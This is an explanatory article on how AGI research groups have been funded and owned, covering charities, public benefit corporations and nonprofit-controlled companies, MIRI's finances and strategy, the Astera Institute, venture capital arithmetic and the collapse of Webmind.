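# How AGI research groups have been funded and owned: nonprofits, companies, consortia and profit-sharing

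## The legal forms and what each gives a funder

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Since the early 2000s, research groups of several kinds have made building it a stated goal. They include small institutes funded by donations, start-up companies, laboratories inside large technology firms and, later, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Most had to raise money for researchers and computers for years before they had anything to sell. The terms they offered funders have largely determined who owns the results and who decides what happens to them.

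AGI research may take decades, may fail, and may yield no useful product along the way. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, recounts that in May 2019 a journalist asked Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, how the organisation would make money. "The honest answer is that we have no idea," Altman replied. He said OpenAI had never had any revenue, had no plans for any, and had made its investors a "soft promise" that it would one day build a generally intelligent system and ask the system to find a way of paying them back. When the audience laughed, he said he meant it. Anyone who funds research on such terms needs a reason other than next year's sales, such as a share in a distant and possibly enormous profit, a say over the technology, an early look at the research, or the wish that somebody should do the work.

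The sums involved have become far larger. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) guessed that $100 million to $1 billion, "or more", would be enough to reach smarter-than-human intelligence. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and $26.0 billion from an accompanying private share sale. That left roughly $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

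### Profit, control and knowledge

Any funding arrangement has to divide the claim on profits, control rights and access to the knowledge the work produces. A claim on profits is a right to part of the money an organisation makes or is sold for. Control rights are the power to elect or remove directors and to approve or block major decisions. Knowledge here means code, papers and patents, and access may mean reading, using or being free to publish them. Contracts and company charters can separate the claim on profits from control, though people tend to think of ownership as one thing because an ordinary share in a company carries both a claim on profits and a vote.

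Suppose researchers start a laboratory that needs $3 million. An investor pays $2 million for shares that carry 40 percent of any profit and no votes, and the staff keep the other 60 percent. A charity holds a single share that elects every director and earns nothing. A chip maker pays the remaining $1 million for the right to read and use all the code as the researchers write it. If the laboratory later pays out a $10 million profit, the investor receives $4 million. If the directors judge the work too dangerous to sell, the investor receives nothing and cannot overrule them. If the laboratory goes bankrupt, only the chip maker is left with anything of value, because it already has the code.

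Real companies also separate votes from claims on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, describes some classes of share that carry votes but no claim on profits, and another that carries a claim on profits but, with minor exceptions, no votes.

Knowledge differs from the other two because any number of people can use the same paper at once, while shares of a profit must add up to 100 percent. But publication is irreversible, and it destroys the value of an exclusive licence. A donor who wants everything published and a company that wants a head start on its competitors therefore cannot both get what they want from the same piece of work, however they divide the shares.

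Five forms cover nearly all the arrangements that AGI groups have tried. In outline, and as American law generally treats them, they work like this:

| Form | Who can put money in | Who can take money out | Whom directors owe duties to | Who can sue or intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Donors, foundations, governments, lenders | No owners; staff and suppliers at fair rates | The charity and its stated purpose | State attorney general; federal tax authority |
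| Ordinary company | Buyers of shares, lenders | Shareholders, through dividends or a sale | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Buyers of shares, lenders | Shareholders, through dividends or a sale | The company and its shareholders, with a duty to balance other interests | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| Company under a nonprofit's control | Donors to the nonprofit; investors in the company | Investors, and the nonprofit for its purpose only | Separate duties for each of the two boards | Attorney general for the nonprofit; shareholders for the company |
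| Consortium | Member companies or governments | Usually nobody; members receive results | Depends on the legal body the members set up | Members, under their agreement |

### The charity and the ban on payouts

A US charity, known as a 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code that exempts it from federal income tax, may charge for its services and finish the year with a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus to insiders. *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that any such payment, however small, is grounds for revoking the tax exemption. Whether someone counts as an insider depends on their influence, whatever their job title, and a close working relationship with the charity can be enough. A looser rule covers everyone else. A charity may benefit them incidentally while it pursues its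 purpose, but it may not exist for their benefit.

A charity may pay reasonable salaries, but excessive pay, cheap loans to insiders, inflated rents and private use of its property can all break the rules. Because losing the exemption is such a heavy punishment, Congress added penalty taxes in 1996. If a public charity pays its director $700,000 for work worth $400,000, the director owes 25 percent of the $300,000 excess, or $75,000, and another $600,000 if he or she does not correct the overpayment in time. A board member who knowingly approved the payment owes 10 percent of the excess, up to $20,000.

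A charity also owes a separate tax of 21 percent on whatever it pays certain employees above $1 million a year, so paying one of them $2 million costs it a further $210,000. This affects groups that compete with technology companies for researchers, but their larger handicap is that they have no shares to offer.

The ban is also much of the reason that donors trust the form. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits do well where customers cannot easily judge what they are buying, as with a hospital or a nursing home, because the form assures them that no owner profits from cutting corners. A donor to AGI research is in a worse position than a hospital patient, because hardly anyone can tell whether three years of theoretical work brought the goal nearer, and the benefit, if it comes, goes to the world at large. The ban at least means that the money cannot lawfully be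 paid out as dividends. It still applies when the charity closes, since the founding documents must dedicate any remaining assets to a charitable purpose. Donors can also usually deduct their gifts from taxable income, and Yudkowsky noted as a further practical advantage that private foundations give almost all their grants to public charities.

A group with one rich backer risks being classed as a private foundation, meaning a charity with few sources of money. The tax authority presumes that a new charity is a private foundation unless the charity shows public support or public activity. Private foundations must follow stricter rules than other charities. For example, a main donor who rents an office to the foundation will generally owe a penalty tax, even if the rent is fair.

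The same ban nearly rules out charities for investors. Someone who puts $1 million into a charity cannot receive $20 million back, however well the research goes. The charity can borrow at a market rate of interest, but few lenders want a project with no revenue and an unknown end date. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and rely on a few huge successes to make up for many failures, but a charity has no shares to sell. So a charity can raise little more than people are willing to give away. That was enough for a handful of researchers, but it became a serious constraint once the research needed large amounts of computing.

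Donors also get little control. A charity's board commonly chooses its own successors, and someone who objects to how a gift was used usually has no standing to sue. The state attorney general acts for the public instead. Large donors influence a charity mainly by deciding whether to give again or by attaching conditions to their gifts.

### The ordinary company

Investors who buy shares in a company get an unlimited claim on its future profits, along with votes to protect that claim. According to Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, shareholders can usually elect directors, put proposals to a vote and inspect the company's books. These rights are meant to stop managers from running the business for their own benefit.

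Each time an AGI group sells ordinary shares, it gives outsiders some control as well as some of the profit, and those outsiders may have different goals. A patient founder can eventually be outvoted by investors who want a product this year. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, also requires directors selling control of an ordinary company to seek the highest value reasonably available for the shareholders. Lawyers call this the Revlon duty, after the case that established it. A board that wanted to accept a lower bid because the bidder had better safety practices would risk a lawsuit.

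### The public benefit corporation

In 2013 Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Shareholders buy shares, vote and receive profits much as they would in any other for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Practical Law (2020) gives employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples of such people. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to.

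The balancing requirement is hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit, so they cannot sue. A director meets the requirement if the decision was informed, free of personal interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a description that fits very few decisions. Even a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, which makes it hard to win damages from a director personally.

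Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less. In a company worth $500 billion, 2 percent would be $10 billion, so listing would make such suits far easier to start. The company must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report or get an outside audit unless its charter or bylaws require it.

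Courts had said little about any of this until 29 July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes as a decision of first impression. The dispute was over a financing that the board of MPower Financing, a PBC, had approved (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). The court held that the Revlon duty does not apply to PBC directors. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the court reasoned that a duty to get only the best price would contradict the directors' statutory duty to balance interests.

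The ruling gives an AGI company's directors good authority to turn down the highest bidder on safety grounds. But it only protects directors who already want to do that, and nothing in the statute lets the public compel others to do so. In a PBC with ordinary voting shares, the shareholders also elect the directors, so they can replace a board that they think gives too much weight to the mission.

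### Companies under a nonprofit's control

One answer is to give investors no votes. A nonprofit controls a company, which sells shares or other claims on its profits to outsiders. The ban on payouts still applies to the nonprofit, which must spend its share of the profits on its purpose, but the company can pay its investors.

The arrangement predates its use in AI and is also found in other industries. A foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg and gives its dividends to basic science and the humanities. A trust is the only shareholder of the group that publishes the *Guardian*, and a charitable trust owns Rolex. Hwang and Lund, who collect these cases, also include Anthropic because a trust has power over its board. They cite research by Thomsen and Hansmann that found foundation-owned companies perform as well as investor-owned ones.

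That is puzzling because nobody with money at stake can dismiss the nonprofit's board. Hansmann's theory does not help much, since drinkers can judge beer for themselves. Hwang and Lund propose that a clear purpose partly substitutes for shareholder supervision by attracting managers and staff who care about it and keeping them in line. They concede that part of their evidence for the success of such firms is anecdotal. The argument may also not carry over to AGI, because a laboratory with no product can drift for years before anyone outside finds out, whereas Carlsberg's customers will notice if the beer gets worse and its sales will fall.

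The two boards can also come into conflict. The nonprofit's directors must serve its purpose, while the company's directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, including the outside investors. The state may also intervene. When the trust behind a school for low-income children in Pennsylvania tried to sell its stock in the Hershey chocolate company, state intervention blocked the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, two legal scholars, later argued that this reduced both shareholder value and social welfare. An investor in a company of this kind has to consider that a public official who does not answer to shareholders may want to stop a deal for reasons different from theirs.

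### The consortium

In a consortium, several companies or governments pay for a project and share the results by agreed rules. They may run it through a nonprofit, a jointly owned company or just a contract, and that choice determines the duties of any directors. Members seldom expect a dividend. They pay for knowledge, perhaps as early access to code or a patent licence, and often for a seat on the committee that picks the research. They therefore bargain mostly over who may use the results, how soon, and whether outsiders ever see them. A member with a grievance can decline to pay next year's fee, which is usually quicker than suing under the agreement.

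## Donor-funded institutes

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was among the first groups to try to build AGI with donated money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs, founded it as an American charity in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant having goals that are good for people. The institute began taking donations in April 2001, after it obtained tax-exempt status. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

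Donors to the institute have no claim on anything it makes and no vote on who runs it. It has operated on those terms for a quarter of a century. Before it opened, Yudkowsky described in unusual detail how he expected its funding to work, so readers can compare his plan with its accounts.

### Budget stages and kinds of donor

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that would start less capable than a person and redesign itself until it was more capable. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity. He set no dates for the institute's growth. It would move to each new stage when it received the money, which he thought was usually a matter of chance.

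Yudkowsky estimated that a "skeleton" institute, with a board, charitable status and the ability to apply for grants, would need $1,000 to $12,000 of legal work. With $100,000 to $1 million, it could employ two full-time programmers, including himself. About $10 million would pay for development teams, professional writers and a central office, but perhaps not enough supercomputer time. Only the last stage, at $100 million to $1 billion or more, would "definitely" be enough to finish the job. He admitted that he was guessing even at the order of magnitude. One of his few benchmarks was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that had spent $404,000 in 1997.

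Yudkowsky expected the money to come from private foundations and rich individuals. A foundation usually pays for a particular project that fits its charter. Many foundations might pay for a program that taught children mathematics, for example, but few for general AI. An institute short of money could therefore end up building the teaching program first, which Yudkowsky regarded as a last resort because it would divert researchers and delay work on general AI. Individuals can fund whatever they like, so the institute could spend their gifts on whatever was most urgent. However, individuals are harder to find and don't publish funding criteria.

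Yudkowsky concluded that only individual donors could get the institute to its last stage, and that the best strategy was to find at least one rich enough to solve its funding problems. He expected little from small gifts, noting that even charities that ask for them typically get 80 percent of their funding from a few large donors.

MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that the institute held $15.2 million in net assets at the end of 2024, of which donors had restricted $6.3 million to particular purposes or periods. Nearly all of those restrictions ended during 2025, and by the end of that year they covered only about $0.2 million of $12.4 million in net assets.

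Yudkowsky also worried about who would sit on the board. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run when a board of funders, who had merely thought the idea sounded cool, loses its nerve or starts meddling with the design. He proposed making it easy for the engineers to leave. The institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and departing staff could take the code and the list of contacts to a new organisation. He conceded that they would still need to persuade at least one major funder, which leaves donors with a good deal of power even with public accounts.

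### The argument against venture capital

Yudkowsky had several reasons for not starting a company. He estimated that a start-up had a 90 percent chance of failing, and that even a successful one would take so long to become profitable that the deadline would pass before the real project began. He thought investors would probably insist on keeping the code private, which would leave him with ten paid programmers instead of one programmer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that any investor would accept people who regarded profit as a pleasant side effect.

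Two years later, in a mailing-list reply, *Re: rambling question on AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) emphasized a different reason for being a nonprofit. He wrote that perhaps the largest reason was the danger of an investor with voting control who says "Make this simpler so it can go out the door in six months". He argued that general intelligence was too complicated to build under such demands, and that six months of work could yield only a toy program that led nowhere.

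The other participant in the exchange, who posted as Reason, disagreed. Reason (2002) pointed out that five developers with $250,000 could produce software in four months that sold for $500,000, and asked what made AI so different. Reason argued that a group's first product did not have to be its final one, and that the group could hire out its staff as consultants, license a single component, or sell a book or a newsletter. In Reason's view, a sideline was hardly destructive if it kept the group running.

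Yudkowsky softened his position the next day. He wrote that tax rules let nonprofits sell the by-products of their work, and that the institute could use the revenue. He objected only to a group replacing the real project with a simplified one because an investor was impatient. He thought real AI research would yield plenty of by-products, but more slowly than an ordinary programming project.

The original arguments look weaker now. The 2010 deadline passed without a seed AI or a nanotechnological war, so there would have been time to build a company. The plan no longer included the thousand volunteers once Yudkowsky gave up on open source. The worry about control holds up better, but it applies only to investors who can vote, and a company can sell non-voting shares. Two programmers with no product probably could not have sold such shares in 2000, though.

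Later events support Reason's view of by-products in the long run and Yudkowsky's in the short run. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell access to one generation of language models while they train the next, so their products are intermediate steps in their work towards AGI. But in 2019, more than three years after OpenAI was founded, Altman said it had never had any revenue. An investor who wanted a product in six months would not have suited OpenAI either.

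Yudkowsky left room for profit alongside the charity. He imagined a separate company, jokingly named Crimson Headgear after the Linux company Red Hat, that would sell discs and technical support for Flare, a free programming language the institute planned to write. Other companies might offer training, consulting or recruitment. These companies would relieve the institute of some work and make some of its supporters rich. He cited Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, whose 0.3 percent of a newly listed Linux company was worth $36 million. The arrangement would have lawfully avoided the ban on payouts, but it depended on people using Flare and on the newly rich supporters choosing to donate.

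### Giving up open source, then giving up building

The plan relied on volunteers to write and test much of the code. Yudkowsky dropped this idea within months. In a note added to the top of the document, he wrote that much of the plan had become obsolete since the institute was founded in July 2000, and that a private research team would now design the AI. He attributed the change to a better understanding of the problem, which made him think the work might take fewer people than he had supposed.

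In July 2001 Reason asked why the institute had not started a project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers work on open-source software. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first operating system of its kind. He added that volunteers tend to join once running code does something interesting, and that an AI might need an enormous amount of code to reach that point. He also said the early work needed a very close-knit team. He was still willing to make tools open source, and that month the institute formally launched Flare, a programming language it cancelled in 2003.

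The argument about danger came later than these reasons. By February 2011 the institute's staff were saying that publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI could work directly against their mission. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute adopted a policy in 2018 of not disclosing much of its research by default, although ten years earlier it had helped to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Secrecy is awkward for a charity because donors, who already find theoretical research hard to judge, cannot judge research they never see.

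The institute also stopped trying to build AI, but more gradually. In 2007 its stated mission was still to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". By 2010 the mission was to develop the theory of such systems and foster a community of researchers. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) says the mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", whoever creates it. The mission statement that the institute adopted in 2013 still includes building AI, but as the last of four activities and only "as necessary". MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, still uses that wording.

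In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) described its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on how to build AGI without catastrophe. This summary omits its early years, when it intended to build one itself. Since about 2022 it has concentrated on warning the public and governments about the race to superintelligence. Between 2024 and 2025, its research spending fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million, while its outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million.

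The institute's donors owned no shares in it, so those who disliked its shift to campaigning against building AGI could only stop giving. A company that had sold shares on the promise of building AGI would have found that shift very hard to make. This freedom to change course is probably the best feature of a donor-funded institute for anyone who thinks a developer should be able to conclude that its own project is too dangerous.

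### What the institute raised and spent

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff and published his notes. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, president Michael Vassar $60,000, and researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. The institute put its costs at about $500,000 a year and its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. These were rough figures given in conversation, and the tax filings show somewhat larger sums.

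The institute had little money to spare. In late 2009 it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, equal to nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. Its 2011 strategic plan describes recurring cash shortages when salaries or event rentals were due, and proposes lines of credit to cover them. With another $500,000 a year, the institute planned to hire two more researchers, run a summer programme for gifted students and offer prizes for solving research problems.

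The figures for its later finances, in millions of dollars, come from the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The last row comes from the audited accounts, which treat investment gains slightly differently.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
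| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |
| 2025 | 4.58 | 7.66 | 12.37 |

From 2010 to 2024 the institute took in about $65 million, less than the low end of the range for Yudkowsky's final stage. Its income was uneven. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded it $7.7 million over two years, and in 2021 cryptocurrency holders, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, made very large gifts. Income then fell by more than 90 percent in one year. Between 2022 and 2024 the institute spent $18.7 million, took in $5.3 million and covered the difference from its reserves.

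MIRI's most recent campaign also raised most of its money from a few large donors. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in MIRI's first fundraiser for six years, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, for a total of $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Nearly 90 percent of the $16.3 million therefore came from three sources, a little more than the 80 percent Yudkowsky had described as typical.

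Reliance on a few donors can also put a charity's tax status at risk. The usual test of public support requires a charity to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2 percent of total support. MIRI reported total support of $18.1 million for 2020 to 2024, so it could count at most about $361,000 from each private donor, and its public share came to 66 percent. But charities may leave "unusual grants" out of the calculation. MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021 and included only $5.3 million, so it appears to have left out about $20 million. Including that money would probably have brought the public share much closer to a third.

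Low pay proved a less lasting problem than it seemed in 2011. Yudkowsky had argued in the plan that full-time staff should be paid properly, because relying on sacrifice wears people out. By 2021 the institute was paying one programmer, Edward Kmett, about $600,000, and in 2024 it paid Yudkowsky the same. Salaries were two-thirds of its spending that year. The institute still has no shares to offer, so it cannot match a company whose staff expect their shares to multiply in value.

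The institute has never had the money for computing on the scale of a leading laboratory. Its 2025 accounts have no separate line for computing. The research programme spent $3,095 on office expenses and $233,104 on contractors, so any spending on computing included in those figures was small. Mathematics and policy research need little computing. In 2011 the staff thought that eventually building friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, far less than a leading laboratory now spends on training a single model.

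### Products as a test of competence

Karnofsky's main complaint in 2011 was that the institute had few achievements that would show an outsider it had the right people, though he accepted much of its case about the dangers of AI. He argued that if its staff had rare insights into AGI, they should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. This would bring in money and prestige, and hold the staff accountable to something other than their own intuitions.

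The institute disagreed, arguing that such innovations might help others build unsafe AGI first. It also gave other reasons for its thin record, including frequent changes of direction. Flare might have impressed people, but Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to work on. Karnofsky doubted that the risks of selling products outweighed the benefits.

Both had a point. The institute's caution was less far-fetched than it may have sounded, because translation software did turn out to be close to the main line of AI progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation. But the institute's refusal left it without a test of its work whose result it could not dispute. A company that builds nothing useful eventually runs out of customers, while a charity can continue for as long as its donors believe in it. Karnofsky's *Thoughts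 on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) treats the loss of donors as the remedy. If the institute would not change and its supporters found his objections valid, their money would go to other ways of doing good.

The institute did sell things outside AI research. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, was slightly profitable, and in 2011 fees for services, the tax category that normally includes ticket sales, made up 30 percent of its income. It sold the conference in December 2012 to concentrate on research, and by 2013 these fees had fallen to $1,203. Books, one of the sidelines that Reason had suggested in 2002, earned it $377,593 in 2025, enough to cover about 5 percent of its costs.

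### The Astera Institute

The Astera Institute, a nonprofit in California, has the kind of donor Yudkowsky hoped for, one so wealthy that money would no longer be a problem. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, co-founded it in 2020, and it has run an AGI programme called Obelisk since then. In February 2026, McCaleb promised the programme "over $1 billion in committed resources over the coming decade" (McCaleb 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*).

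The money pays for research that McCaleb thinks commercial laboratories neglect. Most of them train ever larger transformers on ever more data, and he argues that this could keep the field on a good approach while better ones go unexplored. Dileep George, who came from Google DeepMind, leads a team that designs AI using principles from the brain. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao leads a linked programme that studies how brains produce perception and thought. Astera's *Neuro AI* page lists questions such as how an agent can keep learning from experience and how it can tell which of its actions earned a rare reward. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that George planned to expand the laboratory to 30 researchers in 2026 and to share its findings publicly.

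McCaleb says the work will follow Astera's commitment to open science, because distributed work serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". MIRI took nearly the opposite position in 2011. Astera's commitment does not require the teams to publish, however. Its *Neuro-AI* page describes them as "unconstrained by the need to secure funding, garner profit, or publish results".

A billion dollars over ten years averages $100 million a year, about 13 times what MIRI spent in 2025. For 30 researchers, that is more than $3 million each a year, enough for competitive salaries and substantial computing. It also reaches the top of the range that Yudkowsky thought would be enough, but that range is now out of date. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 and the private share sale alongside it raised more than a hundred times as much as McCaleb has promised. Astera can afford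 to test new ideas at moderate scale, which may be enough if AGI mainly requires new ideas, but a billion dollars is too little if it requires the largest computers.

Besides funding grants and salaries, Astera led a $200 million purchase of shares in the AI company Imbue, according to *AI Research Lab Imbue Nabs $200 Million To Build AI 'Agents'*, a press report reposted by Threshold, an investor.

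Astera depends more on one person than MIRI ever did. Built In SF's *Astera*, a profile on a jobs website, describes it as a private foundation with a $2.5 billion endowment. If that is right, McCaleb cannot take the endowment back, and the researchers' funding is safer than it would be with a yearly pledge. But he is also chief executive of the neuroscience and AGI work, so if he lost interest in it, the staff would have to persuade him, whereas MIRI's staff could look for another donor.

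## Companies funded by investors and narrow products

Few AGI groups have found a donor as rich as McCaleb, so groups that wanted more than a handful of researchers usually had to form a company and sell shares or products. Ben Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science, raised money from investors for Webmind, a start-up that tried to build a thinking machine and closed in April 2001. For years afterward, he paid for AGI research with consulting fees. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in 2024, has raised billions of dollars without selling a product.

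### The sum a venture fund has to do

A venture capital fund invests other people's money and usually has about ten years to return it. Suppose a fund is considering an AGI company and wants to make three times its money on average. It puts the chance of success at 1 percent and assumes that its shares will otherwise be worthless. It also expects dilution, meaning that the company will issue new shares to later investors and so reduce the fund's percentage, in this case by half. The company must then grow in value by a factor of

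3 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 600.

If the company is worth $10 million when the fund invests, it must be worth $6 billion at the exit, when the fund sells its shares after a listing or in a takeover. A fund that paid $1 million for 10 percent would hold 5 percent by the exit, worth $300 million. A 1 percent chance of $300 million is worth $3 million on average, which is the threefold return the fund wanted.

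A price of $6 billion is low for AGI. If an investor thought a successful company would be worth $1 trillion, a chance of about 1 in 17,000 would give the same average return as a 1 in 100 chance at $6 billion. So the sum alone does not rule out AGI as an investment, but nobody can tell whether a particular group's chances are 1 in 100, 1 in 17,000 or nil.

The average also doesn't show how often a fund would lose everything. A fund that made 30 independent bets of this kind would have a 74 percent chance of losing all of them. The real risk would be higher, because all 30 companies will probably fail if AGI is further away than investors think. A manager who lost a whole fund would struggle to raise another, even if every estimate had been reasonable.

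The longer the fund waits for an exit, the lower its annual return. Tripling money in ten years is a return of 11.6 percent a year, but tripling it in twenty is 5.6 percent. To earn 11.6 percent a year for twenty years, the fund would need nine times its money, and the exit would have to reach $18 billion. At an investors' panel covered by the journal The New Atlantis, one panellist said he did not really look more than ten years ahead. Peter Thiel, the investor who had supported the Singularity Institute, said he liked companies that expected to lose money for a long time, because others tended to undervalue them. But his example was FedEx, whose first five or six investors lost money before the seventh made a great deal. Early investors in an AGI company could likewise lose money even if the company eventually succeeded.

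### Should investors or researchers give way?

In November 2007 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, and J. Andrew Rogers argued about venture capital on an AGI mailing list. Loosemore accepted that most funds want technology that already works, but he had seen backers fund projects without knowing whether they were feasible, and he argued that AGI needed the same leniency. He said that his own approach reduced the uncertainty as far as possible, but that no AGI project could remove it in advance, even with a prototype, so funds that insisted on certainty would never get AGI.

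Rogers replied that the funds had little choice, because their own investors could sue them for failing to check a company properly. Angel investors, who put their own money into young companies and answer to nobody else, could accept terrible odds. He therefore thought AGI groups would do better with angels unless their technology was exceptionally complete. He also warned against careless investors, since someone who invests on a whim can later impose other whims on the business. Yudkowsky had feared something similar and chosen a charity, but Rogers recommended finding better investors.

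He said bluntly that Loosemore's technical claim was little more than intuition. He argued that researchers had to prove their projects were viable, and that telling investors to relax their standards would scare them off. In his view, someone clever enough to build AGI could first solve an easier problem in computer science, sell the result, and use the money and reputation to support the AGI work.

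Rogers was right about the funds. Loosemore's ultimatum gave no individual fund a reason to change, because a fund gains nothing from AGI unless it owns part of the company that builds it. But Rogers's advice assumed that people who can design a mind can also pick a product that will sell. McCaleb did make his fortune first, but he is now the researchers' funder.

Loosemore's claim has also held up in part. Nobody has removed the uncertainty in advance, but investors turned out to need much less than that. Language models improved measurably as developers made them larger, and customers paid for them, so investors could see progress long before anyone had built AGI. Neither man's favoured design in 2007 offered investors comparable evidence.

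### Webmind

Webmind had already tested much of this. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) told the company's story a week after it closed. He was one of its six co-founders and had designed its AI, and he acknowledged that others who were there would tell the story differently.

The first money came in early 1998 from the family of Lisa Pazer, a co-founder and former Wall Street analyst, and was enough for about three months. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* then brought in cash from wealthy readers, which lasted about another six months. After that, the company got a loan from a friend and an investment from a small Chicago venture firm, where a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law was a partner. More than once, money arrived a couple of hours before the company had to pay its staff. In 1999 Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange trading at the bank UBS, joined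 as chief executive and invested a substantial sum of his own.

By Goertzel's account, only a few of these investors understood what they were paying for. The rest saw clever people doing something exciting during an internet boom. A partner at the Chicago firm pitched Webmind to others as the ideal investment to discuss at cocktail parties. If it succeeded they would be incredibly rich, and if it failed they could say they had been part of "a really interesting swindle". This approach lacked the careful checking that Rogers would later recommend, and it worked only while money was plentiful. In early 1999 the venture investors prudently advised the founders to take more money than they wanted, but the founders resisted because they expected revenue soon and thought raising more would be easy.

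Webmind grew to 130people, 60 of them in Brazil, and its AGI research team had about 45 members. Goertzel's design treated a mind as a large population of small programs that recognise patterns in one another and create new programs. The team built separate modules for reasoning, language, learning and motivation, and in late 1999 it began rewriting the core from scratch. The first version in which all the modules worked together was ready at the start of 2001. It had more than 750,000 lines of code and was hundreds of times too slow to be taught seriously.

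Meanwhile, Webmind looked for something to sell. Its Market Predictor used news to forecast financial markets. Goertzel reports good test results, but buyers had met too many frauds to believe them. The company then built a tool for sorting messages on financial discussion boards, which interested many potential customers but never quite sold. Webmind turned it into a general system for sorting documents and won a few customers, including the American office of a Swiss bank. These products used only pieces of the AI code. No customer paid for most of the research, and much of the product work contributed little to it.

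Webmind depended on new investment to the end. In summer 2000 it agreed a deal with an overseas media company, which withdrew after eight months of negotiations. Siciliano's friends and associates offered replacement funding, but a major part of it fell through after news broke of a minor scandal about one of the investors. Internet companies that might have bought the software were laying off staff, and Webmind's growing debts deterred new investors, who did not want their money to go to old creditors. On the company's last day, its Brazilian engineers, who had heard little about the crisis, learned by email that they had lost their jobs.

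Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and the lack of an attractive product. He also wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, as some computer chip makers do, because creative research involves dead ends that a business cannot easily fund. He noted that a company can survive slow progress. Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers can use, had been running since 1984 with little to show for it, though he was not sure how it had stayed funded.

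Two months later he judged the company more harshly, writing in *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001), an appeal for investment in his next company, that Webmind had never had a credible business model. He now said it had moved away from financial prediction in 1999 because investors valued financial funds at twice their earnings and internet companies at "infinity times earnings". In April he had attributed the change mainly to the difficulty of selling the Market Predictor. Both explanations may be true, but if the later one is, stock market valuations determined which products an AGI company built.

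The lost investment probably would not have saved the project. In April 2001 Goertzel called his thinking machine three-quarters finished. In 2010, after nine more years of work on the same basic design, he estimated that about 40 percent of it had been coded. He had refined the design in the meantime, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but an investor who relied on the first would have badly underestimated the remaining work.

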